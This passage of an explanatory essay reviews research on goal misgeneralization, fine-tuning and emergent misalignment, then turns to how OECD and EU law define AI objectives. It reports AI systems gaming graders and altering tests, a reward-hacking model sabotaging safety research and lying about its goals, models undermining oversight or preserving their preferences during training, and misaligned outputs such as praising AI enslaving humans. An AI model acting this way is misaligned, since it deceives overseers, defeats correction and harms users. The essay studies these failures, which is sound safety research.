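The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with ones recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

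They then raised one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. Without any retraining, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. This is stronger evidence than Arghal and colleagues had for their language model, because here the information clearly affects what the network does. But the researchers could not send the mouse everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. Other parts of the network therefore probably encode the cheese's location as well.

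The 11 channels track the cheese, the intended goal, and not the corner. Mini and colleagues had a less precise method for the corner. Adding a certain pattern of activity made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting the pattern didn't make it less likely.

Someone who holds the calibration view could also say that the edits faked a sensor reading. If someone holds a match under a thermostat, the heating goes off, but nobody concludes that the thermostat's goal is now a colder room. Mini and colleagues' results give this some support, since subtracting the pattern for cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. An edit would be better evidence of a goal if it changed only which object the mouse headed for and left the network's map of the maze intact.

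### Choices that training left open

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such agents behave consistently when training hasn't told them what to do. They trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and most of the agents then trained on a second object. The test mazes contained two objects at a time, in 276 different pairings. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that

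P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time, the second over the third 73% of the time, and the first over the third 88% of the time. No scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

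One would expect such consistency on the goal-formation view, but Brown and Young's explanation also fits the calibration view. In their model, training on one object raises the value of other objects to the extent that they resemble it, and a tuned instrument could respond in the same way. The model has 57 fitted parameters. It predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages even when Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one.

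Brown and Young's agents generally followed shape rather than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent went to the yellow gem instead of the line. An engineer therefore can't assume that agents will always follow the same feature. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and used a single type of network and game.

Agents retrained on a second object kept their preferences from the first stage, even for features that the second object lacked. If both objects shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. An engineer who retrains a robot on a new target may therefore add a goal without removing the old one.

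### Levels chosen by an adversary

Randomizing the coin's position works only if someone thinks to do it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) instead used a program to search for levels that reveal which goal the agent has learned.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, and one that always finds the cheese averages 1. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and if it stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best average, it may stop at either of these. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish that goal from the intended one make up no more of the training set than the shortfall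 that training tolerates.

Their alternative depends on regret:

regret on a level = best possible reward − reward the policy earns

The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 in most mazes, where the cheese is in the corner, and 1 in the rest. An adversary that picks the levels with the highest regret will therefore show it only mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The training objective, called minimax regret, is to make the policy's highest regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's highest regret is within some margin of the lowest achievable, its reward is within the same margin of the highest possible on any mix of levels from the same space.

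They tested this in three grid games. With ordinary training on random levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the training set in two of the games and 1% in the third. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not enough in every game. In the game with cheese in the corner, every adversarial method worked with 1%. The strongest adversary, which was given the best possible score on each level, succeeded in all three games with as few as one revealing level in 100,000.

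Without that knowledge, the adversary had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved on the level. In keys and chests, agents seldom get a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the adversary's estimates of regret were inaccurate, and one version did worse than ordinary training.

The method also assumes that engineers can generate levels that expose the misgeneralization and that the reward is correct in those levels. For example, an adversary that couldn't remove the yellow tape from the warehouse docks would never expose a robot that follows the tape. The method's successes don't favour either view, since both predict that training on the right counterexamples will help.

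### When must the failure occur?

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study the question mathematically, for idealized agents that always act optimally for their goals. They consider two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training and very different actions elsewhere. If the training method is equally likely to accept any agent that does well, it may produce one with the wrong goal. Real training methods have biases, such as the one towards shape in Brown and Young's agents, and the result doesn't establish which goal they will favour.

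Friedl and colleagues also prove that a bad outcome is certain in some cases. Suppose an engineer trains an AI to judge whether code is correct and grades its answers, but always misses a certain kind of bug. An agent can earn full reward only by missing the same bugs, so every fully capable agent learns to predict the engineer's verdict instead of reporting what it believes. But the training objective itself is wrong in this case, because it rewards mistakes, so this isn't goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues use the term. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training and would make them only on harder code, the bad outcome is again possible but not certain.

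### Language models

When a deployed language model misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether it learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have rewarded such answers. The o3 model that broke promises to satisfy a grader is ambiguous in the same way, since its training rewarded whatever the grader approved.

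Researchers can avoid this problem by building the training set themselves. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was option A. Every training example was factually and logically sound, but the models learned to choose by position. Further training on unbiased questions reversed this, though unevenly.

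Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built an even starker case from a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B. They first fine-tuned it to respond sometimes as "Alice", who answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and sometimes as "Bob", who does the reverse. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always responded as Alice. The model hadn't forgotten the answers, since it could still give them when the questions were labelled A. They designed the model to fail and warn that its failure may not resemble those that arise naturally, so the experiment shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

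They also made a version that responds to dates. Training it on tasks marked 2025 improved its work on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed its performance on those tasks but not on 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on recent work would see good results each time, but the model would still do badly on later tasks.

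The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when an agent acts over many steps, a small gap between the intended and the learned objective can affect many actions before anyone detects it. One proposed safeguard is a process reward model, which grades each step of a system's reasoning instead of only the final answer. The evidence for this safeguard comes mainly from mathematics, where a grader can check each step separately. An agent with the wrong objective may take steps that each look correct, and researchers haven't shown that process reward models would detect the problem.

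## What fine-tuning changes

Unlike the maze and CoinRun agents, a chatbot can already write code, give advice and imitate almost anyone before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore seems to be the stage of training that best fits the name calibration, and much of the evidence supports that description. But researchers have also found that a short, narrow fine-tuning run can change how a model behaves on subjects that weren't in the new data.

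### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposes the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the best-known version of the claim that fine-tuning only adjusts what is already there. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) mostly teaches it which styles and formats to use with people.

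"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports the results of fine-tuning a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote many of the others. On 300 new prompts, human judges found the model's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback 65% of the time. Only 13 of the training examples involved harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the harmful intent was only implied.

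In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a network, using models small enough to examine. In one experiment, they built a network that counts how often one letter occurs in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning data, the second count always exceeded the first by the same amount, so the network could keep counting the first letter and add a constant. Jain and colleagues call such an addition a "wrapper". They could often remove a wrapper and restore the old ability by deleting a few weights or neurons. Fine-tuning a model on its old task also restored the ability after a few steps.

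They warn that a developer could remove a model's safety training in the same way, by fine-tuning the model on something unrelated. Most of their evidence comes from artificial tasks, although they found similar effects in a language model trained on simple children's stories.

"Knowledge" and "format" are vague terms, and critics of the hypothesis have pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving through long periods of fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the vague terms with a length. The complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and

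information a model has about a task = complexity without the model − complexity with the model

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one when the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, but any program that works sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied mathematics, translation and following instructions, and reached strong performance on some of these tasks with 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph.

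They also found that getting the best performance out of a model that had only been through pretraining could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes. After the developers' later training, far shorter programs were enough. Later training therefore changes the model substantially even when it adds little knowledge, because it makes hard-to-reach abilities easy to reach.

### How much of the network changes

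One can also measure how much fine-tuning changes a model by counting the parameters that differ before and after. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for publicly released models. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two of the reinforcement-learning runs and updated only the parameters that had changed in the original runs, they got nearly identical models. They think reinforcement learning changes fewer parameters mainly because the model usually learns from text it produced itself, so it needs less adjustment.

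These counts need some care because computers usually store model weights in a format with few digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before the stored number changes. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) concludes that rounding makes the changes look sparser than they are but does not cause the underlying pattern. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that more parameters change as reinforcement learning goes on, so a count from a short run may not hold for a long one.

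Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, looked for the smallest update that would still work. They froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train 13 new numbers (26 bytes in total). The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. The starting score depends on the test set-up, and in another of their comparisons the model scored 88% on the same problems before this training. On average across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

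Training the thirteen numbers changes more than thirteen weights, because each number controls a fixed pattern of changes spread across the network. The model also has to be able to do most of the mathematics already, and Morris and colleagues note that similar problems may have appeared in the pretraining data for this family of models.

Fine-tuned models may also drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Ji and colleagues, according to which models tend to revert more strongly when they and their pretraining data are larger. One would expect this if fine-tuning added a thin layer to something much bigger.

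The evidence so far fits the calibration view. The engineers' changes are small, they rely on abilities that already exist, and people can sometimes undo them easily. If fine-tuning worked like adjusting an engine's idle speed, a small change for one purpose should have small effects elsewhere.

### Insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a case where fine-tuning on a narrow task had broad effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a chatbot model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples, all of them programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for help with some code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without a warning or any other comment.

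As intended, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks, which the original model rarely did. Betley and colleagues then asked both models eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harmfulness. The original model gave no misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*. They chose the questions partly to bring out such answers, so 20% is not the rate to expect in ordinary conversation.

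The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable one. Other groups produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. All these models are now well behind the best available, but nothing in the results suggests that more capable models are less susceptible.

Three findings count against the obvious explanation based on Jain and colleagues' wrappers, that the new training stripped off a thin layer of safety training and exposed what lay beneath. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models deliberately fine-tuned to accept such requests did so without showing the same broad misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training,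 and so had no such layer to remove.

### The same code with a different request

In the most informative part of their study, a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the assistant's insecure code but changed the users' messages so that each user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. The model fine-tuned on this data did not become broadly misaligned.

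The assistant's responses were the same in both experiments, so if the harm came from learning to produce that kind of output, both datasets should have caused it. But the responses implied different motives. Someone who quietly puts a security hole into a stranger's program is probably careless or malicious, while someone who supplies one to a teacher on request is being helpful. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the assistant's perceived intent, and not just the content of its messages, produces the broad change, as the persona account predicts.

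Members of the same group later ran an experiment with no harmful outputs in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers about matters such as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each answer fitted many people, so checking the examples one by one would have revealed nothing wrong, but together the answers fitted only Adolf Hitler. Owain Evans, who supervised both projects, explained in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that the model gave Hitler's name as its own and expressed his political opinions, although the researchers had carefully kept politics out of the data. The model did this when a question used the unusual answer format that accompanied the 90 examples.

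The control later proved less clean than it first appeared. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) again fine-tuned models on the requested insecure code and confirmed that they answered ordinary questions normally. They then surrounded the same questions with wording like that of the training data, including a note that the request was for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The stated motive still made a large difference, but at least in GPT-4.1, some misalignment remained and appeared when prompts resembled the training data.

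### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a network's internal activity down into many patterns called features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. This autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from the kind of text used to pretrain GPT-4o.

Wang and colleagues compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then tested whether the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most affected behaviour. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious people, including war criminals and fictional villains. They called it the "toxic persona" feature.

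Adding this feature's pattern to the activity of the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers without any new training, and subtracting the pattern from fine-tuned models made such answers less common. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, reports that subtraction removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but not from the one trained on bad legal advice. It also calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument", because answers sometimes became incoherent.

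As with the edited maze network, the intervention shows that the pattern affects behaviour and is not just correlated with it. Because the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, the result also suggests that fine-tuning strengthened a character the model already represented. Much like the persona account, Wang and colleagues propose that strengthening a malicious character lowers the training loss and also brings out the character's other habits.

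The harmful behavior involved more than one feature. Besides the toxic persona feature, several of the strong features concerned sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. Different training sets also strengthened different mixtures of features.

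Wang and colleagues found the same effect in reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for inaccurate advice or insecure code. The model saw only scores for its own answers, never examples of bad answers written by others, yet it became broadly misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A score carries much less information than a worked example, so the misaligned character must have been easy to reach from where the model started.

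The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on about 120 examples of secure code, the misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the test questions. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Good advice in another field seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment while leaving more of the habit of writing insecure code.

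### Why the broad change comes more easily

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed that such a narrow solution exists. To get it, they had to add a KL divergence term to the loss, which penalizes differences between two sets of output probabilities and is commonly used to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. The general solution, which also changes behaviour outside of code, reached a lower loss than the narrow one, withstood disturbances better and had more influence on how the model handled pretraining text.

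A toy example shows how training can arrive at the general solution. Suppose a model's tendency to do harm is a score that starts at −8, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^8), or about 0.03%. Two internal signals can raise the score, each by its strength times its weight. A general signal for "the assistant is malicious" has a strength of 1 in every conversation. A narrow signal for "the assistant is malicious about code" has a strength of 0.5 and is active only when a user asks for code. Both weights start at zero.

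Training on insecure code strengthens both signals, as rewards for going east did at the warehouse junction. The general signal is twice as strong, so its weight grows twice as fast. By the time the model writes insecure code half the time, the weights are 6.4 and 3.2:

score on coding tasks = −8 + 1 × 6.4 + 0.5 × 3.2 = 0

score elsewhere = −8 + 1 × 6.4 = −1.6

A score of −1.6 corresponds to a probability of about 17%, so the model now often does harm in conversations unlike any it trained on. The narrow solution would keep the general weight at zero and raise the narrow weight to 16. It fits the coding examples equally well but requires a much larger change, and training won't reach it unless the engineers penalize changes elsewhere.

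Evans suggests that a general signal is stronger in a real model because thoroughly bad characters are much more common in pretraining text than narrowly bad ones. An assistant that was malicious about Python and ethical about everything else would have what Evans calls "a very weird personality", of a kind that hardly occurs in that text. Evans also says that nobody has a full explanation, since networks can certainly learn narrow habits.

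*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports attempts to get a better outcome by changing the training schedule. Misalignment generally grew as training loss fell, and no schedule led to a meaningfully different solution. Betley and colleagues likewise found that stopping training early was not a simple remedy, because the model's skill at the task and its misalignment did not develop in separable stages.

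Soligo and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on different harmful data end up with the same internal direction for general misalignment, a pattern of activity that researchers can add or remove. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute how general this is. Models trained on medical and on financial advice shared a direction, but a model trained on insecure code had a different one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

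Li and colleagues' own explanation relies on similarity. Before any harmful training, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activity. Then they measured how far its activity on each of 822 other prompts lay from that average. After the harmful training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. When they rewrote some of the data in another format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into small computer functions with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers roughly halved.

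Li and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the model has acquired an evil persona. A model simply instructed to be evil should be evil whatever the question, and on average the harmfulness of the instructed models had almost no relation to distance. But the models differed widely, and in one of the four compared, the instruction produced the same pattern as the training did. A persona could also be stronger in some contexts than in others. The results do rule out a complete change of character that appears equally in every context.

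A response that weakens with distance from the training data fits the calibration view, since we would expect the same of a tuned instrument. The view can also accommodate emergent misalignment if we drop the assumption that people can tell which inputs are close to the training data. A question about gender roles doesn't look much like a request for a Python function, but the network may represent the two similarly.

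### How deep the repairs go

If 120 examples can restore good behaviour, the original change might seem too shallow to worry about. Two later studies give reasons for doubt.

Rao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on alternating rounds of risky and sound financial advice. At first the repair looked even faster than in OpenAI's experiment. About 40 examples of sound advice were enough, and the model then stayed well behaved through another round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and a repaired model could become misaligned again. The model was apparently responding partly to the length of the answers. This makes speed of repair a poor measure of how deep a change went, though it does not overturn the result from Wang and colleagues, who used different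 data.

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies to find out when each one works. For a model trained on insecure code, they added an instruction to format the answer as Python. For a model trained on a mixture of normal recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, they set the questions at sea.

| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the harmful data |
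|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with normal recipes | 0% | 8.7% on being bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

All four models would pass a test that used only the standard questions, but the remedies did not work equally well. Diluting the harmful data mostly taught the model when to misbehave, whereas later training on 10,000 good examples removed nearly all the misbehaviour, even with the cue. The remaining 0.41% would still matter in a product with many millions of users.

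Wang and colleagues' features may help detect misalignment that questioning the model misses. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on their misalignment test.

### Cheating that spreads

In all these experiments, researchers chose harmful data on purpose. Developers are more likely to encounter the problem through *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests so that they pass. Training then reinforces the cheating, even if nobody has written a harmful example.

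A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in the company's reinforcement-learning set-up. As Evans describes it to Qureshi, a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers gave it real work on a safety-research codebase, it tried to sabotage the research. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

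OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found no misaligned answers on their main set of questions. But the models became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, and the toxic persona feature was more active in them. Both companies found that cheating spreads to other conduct, though how far it spread varied.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried a remedy that follows directly from Betley and colleagues' control. During training, they told the model that cheating on the tasks was allowed. Dubiński and colleagues, who call this *inoculation prompting*, report that it substantially reduced the spread. The model can still cheat, but cheating with permission is weak evidence of the cheater's character. If the cheating itself had caused the damage, permission should not have helped.

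Dubiński and colleagues found a weakness in inoculation too. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction that explained the bad code by describing the model as a malicious assistant. The finished models behaved well without any instruction, but some harmless instructions, such as one to be as truthful as possible, brought the misalignment back. The weakness was smaller in a set-up closer to reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4.1 learned from its own false answers to trivia questions. Harmless instructions had no effect in that set-up, and only the exact wording used in training brought back misaligned answers, at a rate of about 12%.

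### A new goal, a different persona or a changed setting?

The evidence that fine-tuning makes small changes is compatible with the evidence that it can have broad effects. The instruction "Answer as a villain would" takes 25 bytes to store, one fewer than Morris and colleagues' update, and it can be that short because the model has already learned a great deal about villains. A small edit can select a broad pattern of behavior, just as changing one bias turned a neuron's "or" into "and". Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with one of the smallest standard kinds of update, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of a single column and a single row.

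The size of an edit, whether in parameters, bytes or examples, therefore doesn't measure its effect on a model's behavior. That is a problem for anyone who uses size to decide how much retesting a model needs, and for legal thresholds for modified models. The superficial alignment hypothesis may be right that later training adds little, but that training selects whose answer the model gives as well as the format.

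There is little reason to call the result of the insecure-code experiment a new goal. The fine-tuned models recommended crime to one user and praised dictators to another, and those responses would not serve any single outcome. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. The side effects share a theme, which is more than the calibration view would predict, but not the purpose that the goal-formation view would predict.

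The ease of reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. Turning a dial changes a thermostat's target temperature in a second, and the thermostat steers towards the new target as reliably as it did towards the old one. A few hundred good examples show that the aligned character was close by and easy to reach, but not what kind of thing the misaligned one was.

The phrase "a changed setting" fits the steering experiments well, since researchers could turn the behaviour up and down with one pattern of activity. It fits less well with engineering usage, where a setting normally has a documented purpose and a known range. Soligo and colleagues report that experts who made predictions in advance failed to foresee emergent misalignment. Researchers still find the relevant features by searching through millions of candidates after the fact, and removing a direction found in one model can make another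 worse.

The best of the three descriptions is that fine-tuning gives the model a different persona, provided that a persona can depend on context. This explains why the implied motive mattered more than the code, and why permission to cheat reduced the harm. It doesn't by itself explain why wrapping a question in Python makes the answer more malicious, which Li and colleagues' measure of distance explains better. Dubiński and colleagues combine the two by suggesting that models learn "conditional personas", which seemingly trivial cues in a prompt can trigger.

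The reward-hacking results look more like the pursuit of a goal than the insecure-code results do. The model that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained named reward as an outcome to pursue and acted against people who might have interfered. Højmark and colleagues found a related sensitivity to the grader in o3. Evans thinks that most of what looks like agency in current models belongs to their personas, but that some motivation to maximize reward may exist outside the assistant's character. Some evidence also suggests that models may act to preserve their existing preferences during training, which an engine controller does not do when a technician changes its idle speed. To settle whether such a model has a learned goal, researchers would have to give it long tasks, block its usual way of earning reward, and see whether it finds another, rather than rely on a few open-ended questions.

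## How legal definitions and courts describe objectives and training

Lawmakers and judges have to describe trained systems even though nobody has settled whether those systems have goals. A law's definitions determine which products it covers, and a court may have to decide whose choice a computer carried out. Their language sometimes fits the calibration view and sometimes comes close to the goal-formation view.

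### How "human-defined" left the definition

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in May 2019. It defined an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This fits the calibration view, in which people supply the objectives and the machine serves them. ISO/IEC's 2022 vocabulary has the same phrase.

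In November 2023 the OECD's member countries approved a definition of an AI system that dropped the term "human-defined". Under the new definition, an AI system works "for explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD explained the change by citing a scientific consensus that objectives can be implicit. This can happen when people write rules that serve an objective without stating it, or when the system is "capable of learning new objectives".

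One example is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules but doesn't "know" that the rules' objective is to protect lives. Another is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly through reinforcement learning from people's feedback. On the goal-formation view, systems acquire objectives in training, so this description is far from the 2019 wording. The explanation gives its authors' opinions, though, which are not necessarily the organization's.

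In March 2024 the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum on the new definition. According to the excerpts in the OECD's *What is AI?*, objectives fall into four categories, which may overlap.

| Kind of objective | Example | Who knows the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and human-defined | A game-playing system with an objective function | The developer, who wrote it |
| Implicit in rules | A driving system with a rule to stop at red lights | The designer, although the system doesn't state it |
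| Implicit in training data | A language model trained to imitate human writing | Possibly nobody |
| Not fully known in advance | A recommender that gradually learns a user's preferences | Nobody fully, at the start |

The category for training data departs furthest from the 2019 wording, because the OECD accepts that the engineer "may not know what objectives are implicit in the data". Training on 90 harmless-looking answers led GPT-4.1 to give its name as Hitler. The researchers who assembled the answers knew what they implied, but a developer who came across them in a larger collection probably would not.

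The OECD's category for explicit objectives works less well because it includes reinforcement-learning systems. The warehouse robot's reward was explicit and human-defined, but the robot learned from its training aisles to drive east, so it also belongs with systems whose objectives are implicit in training data. A regulator who read only the reward code would miss what the robot learned from those aisles.

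The OECD says in the memorandum that an AI system's objective setting "can always be traced back to a human" who started its development, even when the objectives are implicit. But it also says that some systems can "develop implicit sub-objectives" and that some set objectives for other systems.

Both statements can be true, because tracing an objective to a person doesn't show that the person chose it, as with the warehouse robot's "go east." If being traceable to a person is enough, the OECD's claim is almost impossible to refute, since one can trace anything a machine does to whoever began building it. The claim makes more sense as a principle of responsibility than as a finding about training. The OECD deliberately leaves liability out of the definition but adds that responsibility for AI systems ultimately rests with humans.

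The calibration view can accommodate many of the sub-objectives that the OECD's phrase covers, such as finding a user's passport number in order to book the flight the user asked for. The phrase also covers sub-objectives that outlive their usefulness, which are harder to accommodate. The agent in keys and chests, for example, went on collecting keys it couldn't use.

### Objective and purpose in the EU AI Act

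The OECD revised its definition urgently, partly to align it with rules that the European Union and Japan were preparing. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers how to generate outputs.

Other definitions in the Act are closer to the calibration view. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the "use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider therefore sets the purpose, and nothing the system learns can change it. The Act defines training data as data used to train a system by fitting its learnable parameters. This definition doesn't mention objectives, and it applies equally to a chatbot and to the two-parameter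 neuron learning to correct a temperature sensor.

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes machine learning as approaches that "learn from data how to achieve certain objectives". This description treats the objectives as given and training only as a way to learn how to achieve them. But the recital also recognises that a system's objectives "may be different from the intended purpose" in a specific context.

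The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in July 2025, defines explicit objectives as goals that the developer encodes directly, for instance as a cost function or a cumulative reward. Implicit objectives are goals that nobody stated but that may be deduced from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. They "may arise from the training data" or from the system's interaction with its environment. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU's AI Act authoritatively.

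The Commission calls objectives "internal to the system" and the intended purpose "externally oriented". By objectives it means the goals of the tasks to be performed and their results. This does not require the network to represent a goal and plan towards it, as a reader of Ngo and colleagues might assume. In the Commission's example, the objective of a company's virtual assistant might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. The assistant's intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks, which may limit the format of the documents and the subjects of the questions. Whether it fulfils that purpose also depends on things outside the system, such as the instructions for use and how the company fits the assistant into its wider workflow.

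In this example, the objective is only a task description that a developer could write down and measure. It differs from the purpose mainly in leaving out the assistant's place in the company. The example would be more revealing if, during training, employees had given higher ratings to answers that agreed with them. The finished assistant might then tell employees what they already believed, even when the documents contradicted it. "Agree with the user" would be an unstated objective that came from the training data and that an observer could deduce from the assistant's behaviour. It would fit the Commission's description of an implicit objective, and it might also be a learned goal.

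The assistant's implicit objective would be easier to show than a learned goal, because the Commission doesn't ask whether the assistant would find another way to please users if the usual one were blocked. The Commission also gives no method for choosing between objectives that fit the same behaviour, the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

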